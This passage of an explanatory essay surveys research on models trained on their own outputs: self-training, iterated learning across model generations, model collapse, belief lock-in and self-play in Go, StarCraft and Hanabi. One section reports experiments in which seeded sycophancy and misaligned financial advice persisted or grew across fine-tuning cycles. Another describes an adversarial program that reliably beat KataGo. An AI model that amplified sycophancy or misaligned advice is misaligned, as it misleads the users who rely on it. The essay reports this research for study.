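Whether A and B would give the same grades depends on where their standards come from. They share most of their pretraining, including whatever they know about harbours and medieval records. But A's documents about silt may also have taught it which sources to trust, and in that case its grades would favour silt for the same reason its answers do. The theorem doesn't help here because it sets the grade equal to the model's confidence. Fu and colleagues also work out a concrete case only for linear softmax models, which are much simpler than the transformers behind current language models, and they list the extension to transformers as an open problem.

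### Confirmation bias and its opposite

Classifiers that train on their own labels have a longer history. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier first learns from examples that people have labelled, then labels new examples itself and trains on those labels as if they were true. If it labels a routine repair as raid damage, training on that label makes it more likely to repeat the mistake and more confident when it does. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

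But pseudo-labelling can also remove a mistake that came from the initial data. In one experiment in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a classifier learned to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled photographs, so the classifier relied on it. The classifier then trained itself on unlabelled photographs in which hair colour and gender were unrelated.

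Their theory covers a classifier that gives each example a score

s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where x₁ stands for the genuine features, x₂ for the spurious ones, and w₁ and w₂ for the weights on them. The sign of s is the predicted label and its size is the classifier's confidence. Self-training reduces the average of e^(−|s|), which pushes the scores away from zero, while the overall size of the weights stays fixed. Nothing in this rule tells the classifier to ignore hair colour.

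The classifier can learn to ignore hair colour anyway, because hair colour now acts as noise. Suppose the genuine features contribute 2 to a photograph's score, and hair colour adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is then (e⁻¹ + e⁻³)/2, or about 0.21. If the classifier ignored hair colour, the loss would be e⁻², or about 0.14, so training reduces the weight on hair colour.

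If the genuine features contribute nothing, the score without hair colour is 0 and the loss is 1. With hair colour, the score is 1 or −1 and the loss is about 0.37, so training makes the classifier rely more on hair colour. Whether self-training corrects the shortcut or reinforces it depends on how many examples the classifier can already judge from the genuine features.

Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious features shrinks below any chosen level, and that the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically as that level is lowered. The proof requires a classifier that starts out reasonably accurate on the new data and doesn't rely too much on the spurious features. The classes must also be well separated, and the examples can't fall into sharply isolated clusters. Otherwise, the classifier might be so confident about most examples that they hardly affect training,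 while a small group it is unsure about pushes it towards the spurious features. In a simple case with one genuine feature, the classifier ends up as accurate as any classifier of its kind can be. Two learners that began with different spurious features would then come to agree, if both were accurate enough at the start.

The experiments included both outcomes. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose from 81% to 88%, although the training there also kept using the original labelled photographs. In another experiment, classifiers had to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue:

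| How often colour matched the digit in the labelled data | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82% | 91% |
| 97% | 72% | 67% |

This experiment is close to a test of the twins, because the two classifiers had slightly different initial data and each then trained itself on digits whose colour was unrelated to their value. Self-training widened the difference in their accuracy from 10 percentage points to 24. Self-training corrects learners that start above some level of accuracy, which should make them more alike, but here only one of the two classifiers started above that level.

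The correction is possible because the unlabelled examples show that hair colour varies independently of the other features. In the loop that Fu and colleagues analyse, only the questions come from outside. New documents could help A in a similar way if it had learned a shortcut, such as treating every report by one excavator as a report of silt. If new reports by the same excavator described many kinds of sites, A might stop relying on the name. But this wouldn't help if A had learned a false fact that the new documents had no bearing on.

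### How much of the starting point remains?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?*, give a formula for how much of the starting point survives in a small network with one hidden layer. They assume that some unknown set of weights, W*, produces the true labels. The learner has N labelled examples and a larger number, M, of unlabelled ones. In each round the current network labels the unlabelled examples, and training then minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the true labels and on the network's own labels. The result is close to

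λ̂W* + (1 − λ̂)W₀

where W₀ is the starting network. This is a point on the line between the starting weights and the truth. The fraction λ̂ increases with the importance that training gives to the true labels, but it can't exceed √(N/N*), where N* is the number of labelled examples that would be enough to learn the truth without self-training. A learner with 81% of N* can get up to nine tenths of the way to the truth. With a quarter of N*, the fewest the theorem covers, it can get at most halfway.

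If two learners had the same labelled examples but different starting weights, and both ended exactly at these points, the distance between them would shrink to 1 − λ̂ of its initial value, or a tenth if λ̂ were 0.9. More unlabelled examples bring the learner closer to its point on the line, with an error that shrinks as 1/√M, but they don't move that point closer to the truth.

The formal guarantee is weaker than this picture. It limits the final distance from the truth to about 2(1 − λ̂) times the initial distance. This limit is a fifth of the initial distance when λ̂ is 0.9, but when λ̂ is 0.5 it guarantees no improvement. A second, stronger theorem shows that when N is close enough to N*, the learner reaches the truth and all influence of the starting weights disappears.

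In both theorems, every round of training includes the true labels, and these labels pull the network towards the truth. Without them, λ̂ would be zero and the formula would return W₀. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the result makes sense because a network already fits its own outputs perfectly, so training on them wouldn't change it.

### Confidence without new knowledge

A language model that trains on its own answers without grading them should also stay where it is, on average. If A blames silt in 55% of its answers, fitting a large sample of those answers should leave it at 55%. For a model that gives answer y a probability p(y), the average gradient is

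Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Chance will still move A a little in each round, but not in a consistent direction.

In practice, models often do become more confident. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) investigated why in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its answers. They did this for five rounds, using the same questions and training the same model further each time instead of starting a fresh one. The main loop had no grading or outside check. After each round, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different source. They ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

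The model's entropy on the answers it generated fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. The model became much more confident in its answers, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% over the five rounds.

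The model's confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80%. The model had been very overconfident from the start, and its average confidence of 96.3% could not rise much further. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled its initial confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same scaling after five rounds, when the rescaled confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

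They traced the loss of entropy to two common choices in the training set-up. The first was training on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards the one answer it had written. The second was top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. With the cut-off at 95%, the model always picked the most likely token when that token's probability was 95% or higher. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the training data became less varied as the model's probabilities became more concentrated.

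| Training set-up | Share of entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Every answer twice, with top-p sampling | 0.795 |
| Every answer twice, without top-p sampling (one seed) | 0.856 |
| Half the answers twice, with top-p sampling | 0.881 |
| Every answer once, with top-p sampling | 0.944 |
| Every answer once, without top-p sampling (one seed) | 1.003 |

Training on half the answers twice takes as many steps as training on all of them once, so the benefit of a single pass doesn't come only from training less. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, as the calculation above predicts. But in that run, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions fell to 7.3 points below where it should have been, so stable entropy on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee stable confidence elsewhere.

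The idealised self-grading loop would be easy to reverse. Raising a distribution to a power is the same as lowering its temperature, the number that divides all its log-odds. After five rounds with β at 1, dividing A's log-odds by 32 would bring its belief back to 0.55. Sumit and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of real models. They first rescaled the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy and measured its average entropy on the test questions. In each round of training, they then chose the temperature that gave the model the same average entropy. In nearly all their set-ups, this calibrated the model's confidence about as well as a temperature fitted to the right answers. But changing the temperature can't generally repair a poor ranking, in which the model is surer of some wrong answers than of right ones.

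In a variant closer to self-grading, the model trained each round only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident. After five rounds its confidence was 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low when it trained on a random half. Its entropy also fell faster. Grading by confidence should push a model in this direction, but Sumit and colleagues ran the variant with only one seed and treat the result as a warning.

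## Passing beliefs from one model generation to the next

Developers often replace their models, and a new model may train on text that an older one wrote, so A's belief about the port could persist after A is replaced. Suppose A writes reports on the harbour, a second model learns from them and writes its own, a third learns from those, and so on. Researchers who study how languages change call this iterated learning.

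Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed such a chain for Bayesian learners who all share a prior. Each learner computes a posterior from its predecessor's data, samples a hypothesis from it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what data the first learner saw.

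### A chain of harbour reports

Suppose every learner starts with a prior of 0.8 for silt and 0.2 for raiders. Each passes on a single report, which names the cause its author believes in 90% of the time. A silt report raises the next learner's probability for silt to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. A raid report lowers it to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.308. The chances that a belief changes between teacher and pupil are then:

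- from raiders to silt, 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374
- from silt to raiders, 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.094

In the long run, the share of learners who believe in silt is 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094), or about 0.8. The first teacher's influence is multiplied by 1 − 0.374 − 0.094, or about 0.53, each generation. The table gives the probability that a learner believes in silt.

| Generation | First teacher believes in silt | First teacher believes in raiders | Gap |
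|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.002 |

The chain settles at the prior because a Bayesian's posterior, averaged over the data it expects to see, equals its prior. Once 80% of teachers believe in silt, matching the pupils' prior, the pupils receive each report as often as they expect to, so 80% of them will believe in silt too. The chain reaches this state from any start because a teacher with either belief can always produce a pupil with the other.

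More data per generation slows the chain but doesn't change where it settles. With five reports per generation instead of one, the chain still settles at 0.8, but each generation multiplies the gap by about 0.96, so the gap is still 0.66 after ten generations. If reports were never wrong, the pupils would copy their teachers perfectly and the gap would stay at 1. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a belief that every later learner keeps.

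Griffiths and Kalish show that when learners always choose their most likely hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount of information passed on as well as on the prior. In the port example, one raid report is enough to outweigh a prior of 0.8 for silt, so each learner believes the report it receives. Because errors are equally likely in both directions, the chain settles at 0.5. A single report could not outweigh a prior of 0.95, so every learner would believe the silt hypothesis. A language model that writes at a low temperature, and so favours its most likely words, may behave more like these learners.

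### One layer of initial data replaces another

A language model has no explicit prior, but how it responds to a few documents depends heavily on its pretraining, and also on the network's design and the training method. If every generation starts from the same pretrained model and trains on its predecessor's reports, the chain should gradually lose what A learned from its silt documents and return to whatever the pretrained model was inclined to believe. A chain that began with B would end up with the same beliefs.

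This changes if A and B had different pretraining. Suppose one pretrained model has a prior of 0.8 for silt and the other has a prior of 0.3, and every generation in a chain starts from that chain's pretrained model. The chains' final probabilities for silt will then differ by 0.5, even if both chains began with the same report. Iterated learning has erased the influence of the initial report, so the final beliefs reflect the pretraining data.

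The prediction holds for people in at least one setting. Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which each participant learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's responses, and the chains of learners converged to an equilibrium that reflected their own biases. Fine-tuning a language model differs from sampling from a posterior, so the theorem's prediction still needs to be tested on language models.

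### Seven traits in a chain of models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to passing beliefs between model generations. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They seeded open models with one of seven traits: a mystical tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, here meaning reckless financial advice. The seeded model answered open-ended questions or wrote documents. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that output and repeated the cycle.

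GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's at any point from the fourth cycle on. Most chains kept the trait or lost it. In the document experiments, which covered three of the traits, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

Growth was also fragile. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers also reran chat set-ups that had amplified a trait. When they kept the seeded model but changed the later random numbers, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the seeded model too, it grew in only one of 170. Growth in these experiments usually came with a loss of coherence, and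 the most optimistic model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Iterated learning predicts much of this. The original model serves as the prior, and it expresses these traits only weakly, so they should fade, but slowly when a lot of data passes between generations. As predicted, bliss stayed roughly constant when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 answers. In some set-ups, traits lasted at least 20 cycles, though they may still have been fading very slowly.

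A belief about one port might fade faster than a general manner of speaking, because the next generation can learn it directly only from text that mentions the port, and most of what A writes won't. Roe and colleagues considered pessimism about one company, Nvidia, too narrow to survive many cycles, so the grader also gave credit for general cautiousness. But they cite a 2025 finding that beliefs can pass between models through data that never mentions them, so the belief about the port may still spread through text that doesn't mention it.

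### Preference training and restarts

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the main version of the experiment, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. Each cycle also continued from the previous cycle's weights instead of starting afresh.

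Bliss and superstitious optimism rose from cycle to cycle and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. The models mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, growth appeared in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

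Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training after pretraining. But they found no amplification when a single model kept training on its own documents without restarts, so keeping the weights isn't enough to cause it. The preference pairs probably matter as well, because they push the model away from the original in every cycle.

The mathematics of DPO also gives a reason for caution about restarts as a remedy. Let d be how much higher the log-odds of a trait-laden answer over a plain one are than in the original model. With unlimited data and training, one cycle would change d as follows:

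- continuing from the previous weights, d becomes (1 + 1/β) × d
- restarting from the original model, d becomes d/β

The setting β limits how far training moves the model, and a larger β means a smaller change. Roe and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.4, at which both loops would amplify the trait. Their training was far from this ideal, since a typical cycle made one pass through at most 160 pairs. Restarting may have worked because each cycle was too short to rebuild what the earlier cycles had added. A developer who restarts but trains for much longer might not get the same protection.

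The experiments on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models used small datasets, single questions without follow-up, and only 12 test questions per trait.

### Model collapse

Rarely mentioned knowledge is especially easy to lose along a chain of models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a minor harbour tax. If a model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the tax, and a successor that learns only from those documents can't learn about it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of degradation in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu summarise the research on it in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026): the rare parts of the distribution disappear, diversity falls, and the output becomes degenerate. The original studies used a severe set-up. As *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points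 out, each new model trained mainly on synthetic text, and the researchers discarded the real data from earlier rounds.

A chain of models can lose its diversity of views while its starting point still influences where it ends up. Suppose each generation writes 50 documents about the port, and the next generation learns their proportions exactly, with no prior of its own. On average, the share that blames silt stays the same, just as training on its own ungraded outputs leaves a model unchanged on average. But each set of 50 documents is a random sample, so the share moves up and down until it eventually reaches zero or 100%, where it stays. The probability that it ends at 100% equals the share at the start.

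If 90% of A's documents and 20% of B's blame silt, A's chain has a 90% chance of ending with every document blaming silt, and B's has a 20% chance. The average gap between the chains is still 0.7. Each chain loses all its variety, but the starting bias survives in the odds of each outcome. Copiers therefore keep an influence from their initial data that the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem would lose.

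Guo and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about which kind of learner a language model resembles. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and trained on 50,000 passages by its predecessor. One chain began with ordinary text and another with artificial text from a grammar that had no irregular forms. To compare them, the researchers scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. These are the LLaMA-2 scores:

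| Starting text | At the start | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificial | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The difference between the chains fell from 0.11 to 0.02, as we would expect if the pretrained model's biases outweighed the starting text. Guo and colleagues compare this to Kalish's human chains, which settled on rising straight lines within four generations whatever data they began with. But the ordinary-text chain dropped from 0.38 to 0.31 in its last three generations, so it hadn't clearly settled. Two chains can also score similarly on one measure of structure and still contain different claims.

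The chains lost more of the rare forms than the common ones. In the LLaMA-2 chain that started from ordinary text, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their initial diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rare irregular verbs became regular first. "Wrung" had turned into "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. If beliefs behave the same way, a minority account of the port would be more likely to disappear than the standard one.

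The score depended on how passages were selected. Keeping a random 70% of them in each generation made no clear difference, and the score still ended at 0.33. It stayed at 0.48 when the 70% kept were those that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions. Selection by another model can therefore keep a chain from moving toward its learners' biases, but that model's own training data then also influence the result.

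In some loops, the starting point still affects the end state. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeatedly applied a pair of networks that turn pictures of horses into zebras and back. Different pictures settled into different end states, like the sinks in iterated learning. They classify their other image loops, which fed a generator's output back into its training or its input, as forgetting their start. They support this mainly by measuring when a loop stops changing, but a loop stuck in a sink would stop changing too. A better test would start the same loop from different data and check whether the results converge.

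### What fresh data changes

So far, no learner after the first teacher has seen any evidence from the harbour. Suppose raiders did burn the port, and each learner in the first example sees one sediment core as well as its predecessor's report. The core is right 90% of the time, and the learner trusts the two sources equally. The chain then settles at 0.43 for silt instead of 0.8. It stays well above zero because each learner starts again from the prior, sees only one core, and gets evidence from earlier cores only through its predecessor's report.

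Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses models that match their training data exactly instead of starting again from a prior. Let P_t be the model's probabilities after t rounds and P* the probabilities in the real data. If a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, then

P_t − P* = λᵗ × (P₀ − P*)

The same factor applies to the gap between two models that receive the same fresh data. If a tenth of the text is fresh, λ is 0.9, and the gap between A and B falls from 0.7 to 0.07 in 22 rounds. With no fresh data, λ is 1 and the gap stays at 0.7.

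The starting model's influence still goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. This happens if the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. If it is a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the shares add up to only 1, and about 29% of the initial influence remains forever.

In practice, developers usually keep old training text and add to it. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* proves convergence theorems for this kind of training, which it studies because internet archives retain essentially everything that people and models upload. Hardt notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stop a loop from degenerating, but Hardt's analysis also shows that keeping all the data makes the starting point's influence fade much more slowly.

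Suppose A's collection starts with 1,000 documents about the port, and each round adds ten real ones. After 100 rounds, half the collection is new, so half the initial influence remains. Now suppose each round also adds 90 documents that A wrote. Because these match the collection as it stands, they don't change A's beliefs, but they enlarge the collection, so each later real document counts for less. After 100 rounds, the collection has still gained 1,000 real documents, but 79% of the initial influence remains.

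In the long run, the remaining influence falls in proportion to t^−s, where t is the number of rounds and s is the share of each round's added data that is fresh rather than written by the model. If s is a half, cutting the influence to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. If s is a tenth, it takes about ten billion times as many, so in practice the model's own writing would preserve the influence of its initial data almost indefinitely.

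These formulas assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the accidental loss of rare facts that leads to collapse. They also assume that the fresh data cover every relevant context. If none of the new documents contains evidence about the port, the share of fresh evidence about it is zero, however much of the new text is real. The chain converges to the claims in the real documents, which might be wrong.

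Hardt's wider argument covers models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a video site's predictions affect which videos people watch. Suppose the time people spend on a video depends 10% on its quality and 90% on the site's own prediction. With f_t as the prediction after t rounds and f* as the video's quality, retraining gives

f_{t+1} = 0.1 × f* + 0.9 × f_t

The prediction converges to f*, and the starting prediction's influence shrinks by a tenth each round. If f_t were multiplied by a number greater than 1, differences between starting predictions would grow. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of predictions prevents this. Retraining then recovers the videos' relative quality but not their absolute quality.

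### The lock-in hypothesis

People write much of the fresh text, and they may have learned what they write from a model. If thousands of users read in A's answers that the harbour silted up, they will repeat the claim in their essays, and A's successor may learn from those essays as if they were independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

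In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes a new, noisy measurement each round. The people tell the system their current estimates, the system combines them and broadcasts the result, and the people combine that result with their own measurements. Each person treats the system as an independent source, even though its answer already contains that person's earlier estimate, so the same evidence gets counted again each round.

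Let λ₁ be how much the system trusts each person's reported belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the system's, where 1 means as much as their own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group's beliefs fail to converge to the truth. If the product is smaller, they do converge. With 100 people, the loop passes the threshold once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. The condition resembles Hardt's, in that the outcome depends on whether a belief comes back stronger or weaker after a trip around the loop.

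Past the threshold, early evidence outweighs later evidence. Suppose there are 100 people and both kinds of trust are 0.2, so the product of the three numbers is 4. In the model's equations, the weight of an old measurement then roughly doubles each round, and the first four rounds end up with more than nine tenths of the total weight. People can keep measuring forever without moving the group much, so the early measurements act like initial data that later study can't outweigh.

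However, "false" in this theorem means only "not exactly right". In the same example, the first few rounds already contain hundreds of measurements, so the group's final error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. A badly wrong belief requires another cause, such as early evidence that misleads everyone in the same way, which A's training documents might provide.

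The threshold also depends on how trust changes with group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. If the system gave each of 100 people a trust of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, and the group would find the truth as long as people trusted the system less than themselves. Fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human beliefs could also move a population away from lock-in.

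They then simulated the loop in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on one of four contested topics from r/ChangeMyView, as well as a supposed expert whose views were a summary of the group's. In each round, the people consulted the expert and revised their opinions. Opinions became less varied on all four topics and gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the Supreme Court earlier, the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

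The simulation shows that mutual deference can produce agreement without new evidence, but its agents are copies of one small model told how far to trust the expert. Real people might defer less. Some of the shift towards one end could come from the model's biases, as iterated learning would predict, rather than from the loop between people and expert.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. This is some evidence that the new versions caused the change, because other causes are unlikely to shift the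 trend on exactly those dates.

A further analysis compared the same heavy users over time. All six estimates pointed towards a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. A new version can also differ from the old one in many ways other than its more recent human training text. In addition, people may write about fewer topics without coming to agree on any of them.

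Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. They also want simulations in which agents receive new empirical evidence alongside the expert's opinion, because a belief is locked in only if such evidence does not change it.

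## Learning against an outside check

The rules of a game determine who won, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, regardless of what the learner believed beforehand. An outside check like this can stop a learner from becoming more confident in its own opinion just by training on it.

Suppose the port's tax ledger is in cipher, and a decoding is right if the columns add up to the clerk's totals. A gives the right decoding a probability of 0.1, and B gives it 0.8. In the self-grading loop, an answer's grade was the model's own confidence in it. Here the grade r is 1 if the columns add up and 0 if they don't, and with unlimited samples the same kind of update becomes

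π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) × e^(β × r(y))

Each round adds β to the log-odds of the right decoding, no matter how low a probability the learner gave it. With β at 1, five rounds raise A's probability for the right decoding from 0.1 to 0.94 and B's from 0.8 to 0.998, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to less than 0.06. If there were only one rival decoding, five rounds of self-grading would have made A nearly certain of the wrong decoding and B nearly certain of the right one.

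The starting point can still matter, because a real learner is scored only on the answers it writes. If A produces the right decoding once in a million attempts, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 attempts won't include it. In that case, every attempt scores zero, and A can't tell from the scores which answers to try instead.

The check also can't distinguish between two answers that both pass. Suppose two decodings make the columns add up, and A favours one by nine to one while B favours the other by nine to one. In each copy, the update multiplies the probabilities of both decodings by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Both copies end up passing the check every time, but their probabilities for either decoding still differ by 0.8.

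### Go with and without human games

The board game Go gives the clearest comparison, because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate expert players and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compare both with a third program, AlphaGo Master, which used Zero's learning method but started from human games:

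| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human games | Human games | Random play |
| Input | Stones and handcrafted features | Stones and handcrafted features | Stones only |
| Neural networks | Two | One | One |
| Fast simulated games during search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

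Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then runs 1,600 simulations to explore the consequences of promising moves, and usually produces better move probabilities than the network did. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and predict the actual winner, and the improved network guides the next searches. The developers also added random noise at the start of each search so that the program might try moves to which the network gave low probabilities.

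AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, Zero beat Lee 100 games to 0. This shows that a program can do without human games, but not that human games held Lee back, because Zero also had a different network design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

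Master is more similar to Zero. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also kept the handcrafted features and simulated games, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. A cleaner test would train the same system once from human games and once from scratch, then compare the moves the two versions choose as well as their strength.

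Silver and colleagues did measure how often each network's favourite move was the one a human professional had played:

| Network | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate human (mostly amateur) games | 54.3% |
| Zero after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger Zero after 40 days | 51.3% |

Zero had never seen a human game, but it agreed with professionals on half of their moves. That is a lot, because a typical Go position has a hundred or more legal moves. The network trained to imitate human players agreed with professionals only slightly more often, and Zero was stronger than that network within a day.

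Zero also rediscovered human knowledge during training and later abandoned some of it. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. It later discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours it most often played one that is common in professional games, but it later replaced this with a previously unknown variation. It learned about ladders, long capturing sequences that people teach to beginners, only late in training.

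Go suits this kind of convergence. One player's gain is always the other's loss and both can see the whole board, so every position has a definite value under perfect play. Two perfect players must agree on those values, wherever they started, although they could choose different moves of equal value. But neither Master nor Zero is perfect, so the theory can't be used to predict how close they should be.

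### Blind spots in strong programs

In self-play, the rules of the game determine who wins, but the positions that come up depend on the learner's own habits. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it wasn't good at Go in general. In its best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and doesn't detect until too late that the opponent has surrounded it.

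Human experts learned to win with the same trick without computer help. It also worked against other superhuman programs that had been trained separately, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. The weakness probably exists because copies of KataGo seldom built such rings against each other, so the outcomes of their millions of games rarely corrected the mistake. Since KataGo started from random play, the weakness didn't come from human games.

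### StarCraft and the need for variety

In more complex games, a learner without human examples may never try the strategies it needs. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives an example from AlphaStar, their program for a game of building and commanding armies. If AlphaStar has learned to fight with ground units, building aircraft and using them badly will make it lose more often, and random experiments are very unlikely to hit on the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

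AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of human players. After 44 days of playing against a league of other AI players, it ranked above 99.8%. Throughout this second stage, training penalized it for departing from the network that had learned by imitation, and sometimes rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games. Some of its opponents were also periodically reset to the weights learned from human games.

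In a smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of armies, the researchers varied how much human data they used:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

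The version of AlphaStar trained without human data did worse than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Starting from human play and then learning freely gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later improvement came from continuing to keep the program's play close to human play, so the influence of the initial data lasted partly because the developers kept reintroducing it. The experiment was much shorter than the full training run, and a random start might do better with more time.

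### When there are several good ways to play

In cooperative games, many strategies can be equally good, but only if the partners choose the same one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two players each pull one without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that practises with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Another program, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one, and then the two will score nothing together.

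The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players can't see their own cards and rely on limited hints from their partners. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs by self-play with different random seeds and slightly different network designs. Each scored about 24 out of 25 with itself, but pairs of different programs averaged 2.5. In one pair, the first program hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

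None of these programs had any initial data, so chance and network design were enough to make them differ. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) found the same thing in a tiny version of Hanabi, where 30 runs from different random starts split between incompatible conventions. If A and B learned to cooperate through self-play, A might understand a copy of itself trained from a different random start no better than it understood B.

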